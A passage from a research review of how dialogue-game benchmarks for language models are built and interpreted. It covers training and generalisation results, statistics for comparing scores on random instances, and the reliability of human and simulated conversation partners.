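- **Imitation:** the model learns to reproduce the messages in about 7,000 successful games played by many different models.
- **DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization): the model sees pairs of messages or whole conversations, one from a success and one treated as a failure, and learns to favour the first.
- **GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization): the model plays each instance eight times itself, and training makes the moves from its better games more likely.

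In GRPO, "better" means better than the model's other attempts at the same instance. Each attempt with score *r* gets an advantage:

advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts at a Taboo word score 100 and the rest score 0, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is about 43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58.

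The results below are clemscores, with gains in brackets. A clemscore is the percentage of games a model finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games and divided by 100.

| Model and training | New instances of trained games | Untrained games | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 19.39 | 24.58 | – |
| Imitation | 40.11 (+20.72) | 22.53 (−2.05) | 22.77 |
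| Imitation, then DPO on single turns | 33.29 (+13.90) | 20.96 (−3.62) | 17.52 |
| GRPO | 24.89 (+5.50) | 33.92 (+9.34) | −3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before training | 37.24 | 47.37 | – |
| Imitation | 53.60 (+16.36) | 54.40 (+7.03) | 9.33 |

Imitation training doubled the small model's score on new instances of the games it had practised but made it slightly worse at other games. A tester who used only new instances of the practised games would have wrongly concluded that the model was now twice as good at dialogue games in general. GRPO helped less than imitation with the practised games and more with the others.

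Horst and colleagues suggest that a model that only copies transcripts may overfit to their rules and formats, while a model that plays the games itself learns to follow instructions more generally. The two parts of the clemscore fit this explanation. After imitation, the small model finished 50.6% of untrained games without breaking the rules, down from 54.5%, and the quality of its play hardly changed. After GRPO, it finished 67.4%. The higher completion rate alone would have raised its score from 24.58 to about 30.4, more than half of the gain.

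The 70B model is an exception, since imitation improved its play in both groups of games. A larger model may be better at picking up general lessons from transcripts. But imitation also lowered its average on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, from 60.56 to 44.91. The small model's average on those benchmarks fell from 41.86 to 29.95 with imitation and barely changed with GRPO, at 41.52. The team couldn't afford to run GRPO on the 70B model, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO's advantage holds at that size.

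### Eleven attempts in 2026

In 2026, LM Playschool ran a public challenge with Playpen as the practice environment. Teams could train any model in any way, and the organisers tested the trained models on a private version of *clembench*. They measured each entry's improvement over the model it started from.

One entrant, Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, gives the official results for all eleven submissions. The private test had 1,272 episodes of familiar games and 360 episodes from game families that the teams hadn't seen. Another entry comes from Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*. All the entries below started from Qwen3.5 models of different sizes:

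| Entry | Size of starting model | Familiar games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLP | 9B | 59.23 (+18.11) | 22.09 (−2.82) |
| DAIR, imitation only | 2B | 46.57 (+33.16) | 15.62 (+11.90) |
| Huq and Madhyastha | 2B | 46.26 (+32.85) | 10.25 (+6.53) |
| Li | 2B | 41.17 (+27.76) | 7.88 (+4.16) |
| SLED-BSU | 27B | 56.36 (−7.98) | 30.02 (−13.49) |
| Average change, all eleven entries | – | +13.3 | −0.4 |

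Only four of the eleven entries improved on unseen games. All four started from the 2B model, which scored just 3.72 before training, so its score could not fall much. The best of them reached 15.62, still below the untrained 4B model's 17.99. On familiar games, LLP's training brought a 9B model close to the untrained 27B model's score of 64.34, but on unseen games the 9B model scored about half of the 27B model's 43.51.

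Li's entry shows how narrow a gain on "unseen" games can be. After general training on many games, Li concentrated on Wordle, where the 2B model kept repeating guesses or using words of the wrong length. In one game it worked out which letters were in place, then guessed "ringer", which is one letter too long. Three new variants of Wordle accounted for 82.5% of all the improvements on unseen games. But the entry's scores on hidden instances of the ordinary Wordle games stayed between 3 and 10, so skill at Wordle doesn't easily explain even this narrow gain.

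### Does reinforcement learning solve the problem?

Reinforcement learning can produce much larger gains in the training environment than in others, although the *Playpen* results might suggest that it avoids overfitting to a generator. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in one of five text environments at a time, such as an online shop or a simulated household, and tested it in all five. The environments require a series of decisions but involve no conversation partner. On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others.

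After the model trained in BabyAI, a small grid world, its score in the online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the model may have learned to depend on the list.

More varied training seems to help more than extra practice of the same kind. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new two-player games of three types: placing pieces on a grid, betting and negotiating. A large model played the games against itself, and a smaller one, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from the large model's reasoning and moves. They then tested the smaller model on 13 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and logic, none of which were games.

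With the number of transcripts fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, adding transcripts raised the average from 57.0% to 62.3%, but it levelled off at about 1,000 transcripts. A developer with a single generator can increase only the number of transcripts. The gains also depended on the larger model's reasoning. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8%, below the 45.5% that the model scored before training.

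### Skill or habit?

Much of what these models learned was how to take part in a game at all. In the public version of the test, the first stage of Huq and Madhyastha's training raised the share of games their model finished validly from 28.6% to 85.6%. Average quality rose less, from 41.7 to 53.5. Even if quality had not changed, the higher share of valid games would have produced about 70% of that stage's gain in clemscore.

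A model may follow a format because it reads the instructions, or because it has learned that answers in this collection of games start with a certain word. Either raises the score on new instances, but only reading the instructions is a skill that also works in a new game with a different format. That may be why so many of the challenge entries did badly on such games.

A model can also learn habits about the decision itself. After training on thousands of DialOp's Planning instances, it might learn to propose three places close together without asking any questions, which would fail with a tourist who barely minds the distance. A model that had learned to ask which preferences matter most would do well with any tourist. To tell which a model has learned, the tester has to change whatever the habit depends on, which here is how much the tourist minds distance.

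### Tests that change more than the numbers

The easiest thing to change is the size of the problem. A tester could train a model on Assignment problems with 8 reviewers and test it on problems with 10. Reading out the whole table then takes longer, because it has 100 cells instead of 64, and a memorised routine for eight rows may fail. But the rules and wording stay the same, so success shows only that the method works on larger tables. Xi and colleagues found strong transfer of this kind within an environment. Training on easy tasks in the online shop raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while the gains in other environments were small. A poor result is also ambiguous because larger problems are harder for any model, so the tester needs to know how much the score falls for a model without this training.

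Changing the theme, for example from reviewers and papers to nurses and shifts, keeps the difficulty nearly the same. If the model still succeeds, it isn't tied to the vocabulary of conferences, though it could be using a trick that works only on this kind of table. A new theme can also introduce assumptions, so a model might avoid giving a nurse a night shift because it sounds tiring, even though tiredness isn't in the table.

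To check that a rewritten game is still the same game, Li and colleagues run both versions from the same seed, translate each move from one version to the other, and reject the rewrite if any outcome differs. DialOp's generators also use seeds, so a tester could check a new theme in much the same way.

Changing a rule tests whether the model reads the instructions or plays from habit. In Assignment, for example, a reviewer might be allowed to take two papers. But the new rule has to affect the outcome often enough that ignoring it lowers the score. In the *GameSmith* collection, one possible change to noughts and crosses forbids the centre square on the first move. Across all the games, rule changes altered the outcome in 2% to 100% of matched games, depending on the change. A model could ignore a change that affected only 2% of games and lose very few points. For DialOp, the tester could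 calculate how often the old best matching remains best under the new rule, and discard rules that rarely make a difference. A new rule may also make the task harder, as with MaxxBench's altered programming tasks.

Holding back a whole task gives better evidence of general skill. A developer could train on Assignment and Planning and leave Mediation for the test. The result depends heavily on which task the tester holds back. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) found this in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, where they trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on one role in one *clembench* game at a time. Training a model to give drawing instructions raised its quality score by 20 points in a game where it had to describe a picture so that a partner could pick it out. Training on the describing game lowered its score at giving drawing instructions by 12.9 points.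 In Taboo, training as either the describer or the guesser made the model worse at the other role.

Momentè and colleagues call their work exploratory. They held out only 20 transcripts per role to supply the test instances, so a few games could account for some of these differences. Still, a single held-out task can make training look more or less general than it is. DialOp has just three tasks, and the fairest test would hold out each in turn.

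The held-out task also has to be new to the model. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, then tested generalisation partly on τ²-bench. The largest model scored 67.3 in retail, 45.4 in airline and 28.3 in telecom. τ²-bench changed the tools and policies in retail and airline but kept the two settings, so those scores are closer to a test of changed rules than of a new setting. Only telecom was absent from the training tasks.

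Finally, a tester can keep the generator private so that developers can't practise on it, but its problems may still resemble public ones. The final test in the LM Playschool challenge was private and included both familiar and unseen games. Across the eleven entries, scores on the public test had a correlation of 0.93 with private scores on the familiar games, but only 0.30 with those on the unseen games. Eleven entries are too few to measure the second correlation precisely, but the contrast is large. Hiding the instances made little difference when teams could practise the same games in public.

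Outsiders can't inspect a private generator for mistakes, and it may not stay private. Li's paper already links to a repository for the challenge's closed test set, so the next round will probably need new games.

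## How can scores on different random instances be compared?

Drawing new instances makes answers to earlier ones useless, but it also changes how hard the test is. If two models each play 100 of DialOp's Planning instances from separate draws, one may score higher only because its instances were easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams from different years. If one student gets 50% this year and another got 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier.

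### What scaling leaves out

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration* scales rewards to between 0 and 1, which puts all the instances in the same units but doesn't make a high reward equally easy to earn. Suppose two tourists each have only five possible itineraries:

| | Points for each itinerary | Rewards after scaling | Average reward for choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tourist | 10, 9, 9, 8, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.72 |
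| Second tourist | 10, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.28 |

An agent that ignores both tourists scores much higher with the first. The conversations can also differ in difficulty, since one tourist may mention everything important at the start while another has to be asked.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a model's score on a question as its expected score on that question plus random variation. For a generated instance, it helps to split the expected score again:

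score = *a* + *d* + *e*

Here *a* is the model's ability, meaning its average score over all the instances the generator could produce. The instance's difficulty, *d*, is how far that instance raises or lowers the score. The last part, *e*, is luck within a single conversation, such as an opening question that happens to reveal the most important preference.

Suppose *d* has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.20 and *e* has an SD of 0.15. Two models play 100 games each, and one leads by 0.05. The standard error is the typical size of the error in that lead:

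| | Separate draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, one game each | 2 × (0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.125 | 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 |
| Standard error, 100 games each | √(0.125 / 100) = 0.035 | √(0.045 / 100) = 0.021 |
| 95% interval for the lead | −0.02 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Games per model for a standard error of 0.021 | 278 | 100 |

When both models play the same instances, *d* is the same for both, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The same lead of 0.05 could easily be luck if each model played a separate draw, but probably isn't if they shared one.

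The tester has to subtract one model's score from the other's on each game and calculate the standard error from those differences. Publishing only the two averages and their separate standard errors would hide the extra precision. Testing both models on the same draw doesn't make either model's own average more precise, and its standard error is still 0.025.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, this tester would need 142 games per model on a shared draw or 393 on separate draws.

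### When models find different instances hard

The calculation assumes that a hard instance lowers both models' scores equally, which may be wrong. For example, always proposing three places close together helps a model mainly when the tourist hates travelling.

What matters is the correlation between the two models' expected scores across instances. If it is *r*, the variance of the difference for one game each is:

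2 × 0.20² × (1 − *r*) + 2 × 0.15²

| Correlation (*r*) | Standard error, 100 shared games | Separate games per model for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 278 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 147 |
| 0 | 0.035 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 0.041 | 76 |

Testing two models on the same random instances gives a less precise comparison than testing them on separate ones only if the instances one model does well on tend to be those the other does badly on. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models.

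The benefit of pairing varies in practice. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image models' answers before and after changes to the same pictures. Pairing the answers cut the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, much as in the worked example, but by less than 10% for the most extreme changes. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found in simulated economies that shared seeds help when the compared results rise and fall together across seeds, and otherwise do no better than independent runs.

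A low correlation also makes the average harder to interpret. If one model does better with tourists who hate travelling and the other does better with everyone else, which model has the higher average depends on how often the generator produces each kind of tourist. The tester should then report scores for the two groups separately.

### Playing the same instance more than once

Repeating an instance *K* times and averaging the results divides the variance from luck by *K*. It doesn't reduce the variance that arises because different instances are hard for different models. With a correlation of 0.5, playing 100 instances once each gives a standard error of 0.029, while playing 25 instances four times each gives 0.045 for the same number of games. A tester with a generator should therefore usually play new instances rather than repeat old ones.

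Repeats are more useful when the instances are limited, as with τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang finds that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing or repeats, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. He also finds that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, although all his data come from right-or-wrong tests.

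The two SDs used here are invented, but a tester can also estimate them from a small pilot with repeats. Results from the same instance are related, so 25 instances played four times should not be treated as 100 independent results. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small. In his case, the groups were reading questions about the same passage.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the luck. At zero, a model that would otherwise pick the right one of two answers 60% of the time would always be right, and one that would pick it 40% of the time would always be wrong. The luck is then fixed for each question, so repeating the question can't average it out.

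*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical replies either. Li accidentally measured some of the variation between runs in the *clembench* games. Two of his training stages changed nothing, so he tested the same model three times and got scores of 43.85, 44.09 and 43.35. Thirteen of the 14 games had identical transcripts. The text adventure differed because Python went through an unordered collection in a different order. Huq and Madhyastha got 11.91 for the untrained 2B model, while the challenge's organisers got 13.05.

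Li's three runs all used the same 67 instances, so their narrow spread doesn't measure how much the score would change with a new draw of instances.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proposes giving the models the same random numbers for choosing their words, so that they share some of the chance variation in their output too. This requires control over how the models generate text, which outsiders rarely have with commercial models. The method may also help less in a long conversation, because the two models will soon be replying to different messages.

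### A new draw for each round

Testing every model on the same random instances defeats the purpose of a generator, because those instances will eventually leak. Generating new instances for each model avoids this problem but makes comparisons noisy. The leaderboard for *TeamBench* (2026), a test of teams of agents, draws new seeds for each submission despite this noise.

A compromise is to test models in rounds:

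1. Draw new seeds and keep them secret.
2. Run every model in the round on those seeds with the same code.
3. Publish the seeds and transcripts when the round closes, and don't use those seeds to rank later models.
4. In the next round, run several old models again on the new seeds.

*FM-Bench* (2026), a management simulation with competing agents, already handles its seeds much like this. It combines a public number with a secret one to produce each seed, so nobody can predict the instances even though the code is public. After the round, it releases the seeds so anyone can replay the games.

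If a program draws random events during a game, one extra action by a model can change every later draw, so two games with the same seed no longer match. DialOp avoids this problem by drawing everything before the conversation starts. In *FM-Bench*, each random event instead depends on what it affects and the simulated day, not on how many draws came before it.

Step 4 links the rounds through a model scored in both. Suppose models A and B score 0.62 and 0.65 in spring. In autumn, A scores 0.58 on the new instances and a new model, C, scores 0.66. The autumn instances seem to be 0.04 harder, so C would have scored about 0.70 in spring, 0.05 more than B.

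The standard error of that estimate is 0.030, using the SDs from the worked example and assuming that difficulty affects all models equally. It would be 0.035 without the link and 0.021 if B and C had played the same instances. Using the average of five old models as the link reduces it to 0.023.

Running C on the spring seeds would be simpler, but those are now public and C may have trained on them. The old models can't have trained on the autumn seeds. Models with downloadable weights make the best links, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. A scripted player, like the one that *FM-Bench* runs alongside 15 language models, would never change, although a harder set of seeds might affect it differently than it affects language models.

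Rounds are also easier to compare if each has the same mix of easy and hard instances, which is called stratifying. Suppose half of a generator's instances raise scores by 0.15 on average and half lower them by 0.15. Drawing exactly 50 of each reduces the standard error for separate draws from 0.035 to 0.028. Stratifying makes no difference on a shared draw if difficulty affects both models equally, because the difficulty already cancels.

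The tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models being tested. For Planning, a program could calculate the average reward over all 9,139 sets of places. That measures how well a random choice would score on average, but not how hard it is to find out what the tourist wants.

### What to publish with a score

A published seed is useful only if the version of the code is published with it. *FM-Bench* stores all the settings and the versions of the code and scoring rules with every result. Li recorded the exact versions of the data and game code for his own tests, but notes that the challenge's official results don't include the version of the game code.

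Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error of each score, and the difference between each pair of models with its 95% interval. Wang also wants the score on every question, so that others can compare any two models later.

Where these are missing, Wang's rule of thumb for right-or-wrong tests is that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. τ²-bench has 114 telecom tasks, so if two models each solve about half of them, a gap of less than about 9 points could be due to chance.

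Large leaderboards need more caution because they involve many comparisons. Twenty equally good models make 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to more than two models at once.

### The 2024 re-run of clembench

Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *clembench2024*, tested whether models rank similarly on new instances. They created new instances for every game and compared the results with an earlier run for the 19 models that were in both. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.71, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. This means that about 25 of the 171 pairs of models were in the opposite order in the new ranking.

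Beyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark measures skill at the games rather than at particular instances. But they had also corrected some of the rules for reading and scoring the models' replies, and they warn that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. The 25 changes could come from the new instances, the corrected rules or luck.

The scores didn't all move in the same direction, as they would have if the new instances had simply been harder:

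| Model | November 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60.90 | 51.09 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 60.33 | 51.99 |
| Claude 2.1 | 36.38 | 32.50 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 19.72 | 23.64 |

A tester who used GPT-4 to link the two runs would conclude that the test had become about 9 points harder, while one who used OpenChat would conclude that it had become 4 points easier, so no single correction can link the runs. Running the new code on the old instances would have separated the effect of the new code from that of the new instances. Rescoring the old transcripts would not have been enough, because a game that stopped at a formatting error has no later moves to score.

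A rank correlation also depends on how close the models' scores are. With 100 shared games per draw and the SDs from the worked example, two models 0.05 apart would swap ranks between draws about 2% of the time, but two models 0.02 apart would do so about 29% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data in tables, notes that two rankings from limited samples agree less with each other than either does with the true ranking, since both contain errors. Each *clembench* run may therefore have ranked the models more accurately than the correlation of 0.71 suggests.

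### Cleaner replications

In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models design robots to push each other off a platform. They then replayed the tournament on two separate sets of 11 seeds, keeping the robots and everything else the same. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 kept their order, which gives a tau of 0.91. However, the language models had finished their work before the matches began, and the seeds affected only details such as where the robots started. In contrast, a new DialOp seed changes the whole problem, and the model has to hold a new conversation about it.

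*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) found similar stability in forecasting. It regenerated a benchmark with ten seeds and ranked seven models on its short-range forecasts. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.987, on a scale that also runs from −1 to 1. The seeds only altered existing data series, which again is a smaller change than drawing new problems.

For dialogue games, the closest replication comes from the LM Playschool challenge. Li's table of official results gives scores for 16 systems, five untrained and eleven trained, on both the public test and the private test of familiar games. The two tests ranked 114 of the 120 pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.90), even though the public test had only 72 conversations. In each of the other six pairs, the two systems were less than five points apart on the public test.

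This is better evidence than the 2024 re-run, because the organisers tested all the systems in one evaluation. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the instances, because the private test also added two games and questions from five exam-style benchmarks. The systems' public scores also ranged from 10.67 to 60.30, so most pairs of systems were easy to rank.

A researcher could test this more directly with DialOp by running ten models of similar ability on two sets of 100 seeds, with the same code, prompts and conversation partner, and comparing the two rankings. Running some of the instances more than once would show how many of the changes in rank came from chance differences between runs.

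## Who plays the other side of the conversation, and can that partner be trusted?

A generator can invent a tourist who wants live music and hates travelling, but a conversation partner still has to play that tourist. The score therefore depends on both players and, as in the game Taboo, either may be responsible for a low score.

Testers have four main choices of partner:

| Partner | Advantage | Problem |
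|---|---|---|
| A person | The reactions are real | People cost money, and no two behave alike |
| Another copy of the model (self-play) | It is cheap and needs nobody else | Each model gets a different partner, and a weak model gets a weak one |
| One user simulator for every model | All models face the same partner | The simulator may not behave like a person |
| A recorded human conversation that models finish | The conversation starts well | It doesn't show whether the model could have started it well |

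### DialOp with people and with GPT-3

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration* describes tests with three of these partners. The 409 conversations between people served as the standard for comparison and earned roughly 90% or more of the maximum reward in each task. Conversations were longest in Assignment, averaging 18 messages compared with 9 in Planning.

Next, 13 students and contractors had 77 conversations with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, a version from 2022), which played the assistant. Its prompt included one or two of the human conversations as examples. These pairs earned lower rewards and had longer conversations than the human pairs. GPT-3 often got stuck making similar proposals, and the researchers told people to accept the best one they could get. Without that instruction, the conversations could have been even longer.

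GPT-3 invented flights, ignored people who repeatedly told it they couldn't travel on a Friday, and sometimes proposed flights in Mediation after consulting only one of the two friends. Counting message types would not have revealed these faults, because Lin and colleagues saw no major difference between the human pairs and the pairs with GPT-3 when they had GPT-4 label each message by type, such as question, explanation or proposal.

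In self-play, GPT-3 also played the tourist or the other organiser. On the instances people had already played, rewards were lower than in either of the other tests, and the conversations were longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that human partners had partly made up for GPT-3's failures by volunteering useful facts and keeping the conversation on track.

GPT-3's score with people may partly reflect those people's skill. Its self-play score depends partly on how well it plays the tourist, a skill it wouldn't need as a travel agent for real tourists.

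### Finishing a human conversation

To find out where GPT-3 went wrong, Lin and colleagues used what they call prompted self-play. They kept the first 50% or 75% of the messages in a human conversation and had GPT-3 finish it in both roles. They told the model to make its final proposal when the conversation was nearly as long as the human one. In a third version, they kept everything except the final proposal, so GPT-3 only had to make a decision.

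By that point, the people had exchanged the information they needed. A bad proposal would suggest that GPT-3 had trouble using that information, even if it could have obtained it.

| Task | Effect of giving GPT-3 more of the human conversation | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rewards rose, but stayed well below those of human pairs | It used some of what people had said, but couldn't find the best set of places |
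| Assignment | GPT-3 failed in every version | It couldn't turn the scores under discussion into a good matching |
| Mediation | Rewards stayed well above those of random proposals, but didn't improve | It could discuss flights sensibly, but didn't choose the best pair |

A better partner would therefore not have helped GPT-3 much in Assignment. A program that calculates the best matching might have helped more, and Lin and colleagues recommend such tools. An ordinary self-play score would have been low whether GPT-3 had failed to ask, answer or calculate.

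### Newer models in self-play

There appears to be no published test of newer models on DialOp, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The closest substitute is *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who call DialOp the closest related work. They generated 60 instances of each of three tasks. In two, a pair of agents plans a menu, and each agent knows only some of the ingredients and the guests' tastes. In the third, a leader and two workers divide ten jobs. The score is the percentage of the best possible reward, and a plan that breaks a constraint scores zero.

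For the job task, Wang and colleagues separated two effects of having a partner. They compared ordinary self-play with a single agent that had all the information, and with a group of agents that each had all the information and could still talk. These are the scores without calculation tools:

| Model | Information divided, agents talk | One agent has everything | Every agent has everything, agents talk |
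|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Dividing the information lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 15 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 34. But conversation also let the agents catch each other's mistakes, which raised GPT-5.1's score by about 4 points and GLM-4.7's by about 21. For GLM-4.7 the two effects almost cancelled out, so a tester who compared only the first two columns would conclude that dividing the information did no harm.

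On the easier menu task, which gives the guests' tastes as numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 in self-play and 96.7 alone with all the information. With written descriptions of the tastes instead, it scored 56.0 in self-play and 90.7 alone. Only 60% of its self-play menus were valid, and those averaged about 93, so nearly all of the loss came from menus that broke a constraint. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning, so the models may be capable of more. They also didn't test people or mixed pairs of models.

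In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested mixed pairs of models. They generated small mazes, gave each of two agents a map with about half the squares hidden, and required them to agree on every move. Almost all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The researchers also tested each model alone with both half-maps to check how well it could combine them.

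In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column, and the other used column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the partner had no immediate sign of the mistake. Two copies of the same model can therefore use different conventions. When two different models were paired, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first, and letting the stronger model begin before handing over to the weaker one recovered much of the loss. A score from a mixed pair is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which model started.

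### Language models as customers

A fixed user simulator, such as the customer in τ-bench, gives every model the same conversation partner. Two studies in 2026 had people play the customer instead, to test whether an agent's score with the simulator predicts its score with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person carried out four of 18 retail tasks by chatting with GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen these tasks by running GPT-4o with a simulated customer five times per task, then picking three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%.

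The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with people in the United States. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Across all six levels, the typical gap between the simulator and people was 15.1 points.

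Some of this gap would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the lowest group were probably easier than they looked. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could also have a large effect.

Other results don't depend on how the tasks were chosen. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. A simulator that writes in one style produces a single success rate for all users, so it can't show these differences.

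Seshadri and colleagues also ran the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with four different customer simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents on a leaderboard could differ by that much only because their developers used different customer simulators.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human customers with simulated ones on all 165 retail and airline tasks. They had 451 people play the customer, with three people on each task, and always used GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people were.

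The simulators also wrote differently:

| | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages, Seshadri and colleagues | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Messages with a question, Seshadri and colleagues | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Short messages, Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 14.6% | 7.3% |

Zhou and colleagues combined many such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each habit, they compared the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

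similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7. The index averages four groups of habits with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when groups of people were compared with each other.

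A similar success rate doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because a simulator that follows instructions badly could match the human rate by accident. Four models trained specially to imitate people or play roles gave the agent lower success rates than people did, but they also scored low on the index. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following complicated instructions.

Better instructions don't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it act more like the people in their study. On 50 tasks, some of its habits improved, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower change. Asking their simulator to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups it had represented worst. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators with the real users in 795 conversations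 and found that some that seemed human to automatic judges still differed from people in the variety of their vocabulary.

The human results also need some caution. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulators. Most of the participants were paid to pretend that they wanted to return or exchange something. A person who really wants to do so is less likely to forget what to ask for, so the true success rate with customers could be higher than either study suggests.

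### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked whether simulators obeyed the benchmark's own rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information, rather than how human they seemed. They tried seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ²-bench software, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. Each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the whole range.

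In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one rule. The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for.

When the simulated customer said too much, the agent's success rate fell by only about 4 points on average, so a tester who looked only at the scores would probably miss the fault. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when this happened. It got full marks for a task that no longer tested whether it would look for the missing information. By contrast, when a simulator abandoned or changed its goal, the success rate fell by about 52 points.

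Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the checks and graded the conversations, and one of the researchers reviewed only a sample. In the telecom tasks, a simple program found 54 conversations in which the customer never took a required action. The grader had passed 23 of them on every check, so the true number of faults may be higher than reported.

Obeying the rules can also make a simulated customer less realistic. The rules forbid the customer to volunteer a phone number, although many real customers would. A perfectly obedient simulator would also never forget part of its request, but customers' mistakes caused most of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues saw with human customers.

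### Giving the simulated customer a phone

Barres and colleagues partly address these problems by letting the environment control some of what the simulator can do and know. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the simulated customer has only written instructions. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer also has a simulated phone, with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer can look it up instead of making up an answer. If the customer switches off airplane mode, later readings reflect the change.

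To see whether this helped, two people reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles:

| Tasks | Conversations | Any simulator error | Error that made the task impossible |
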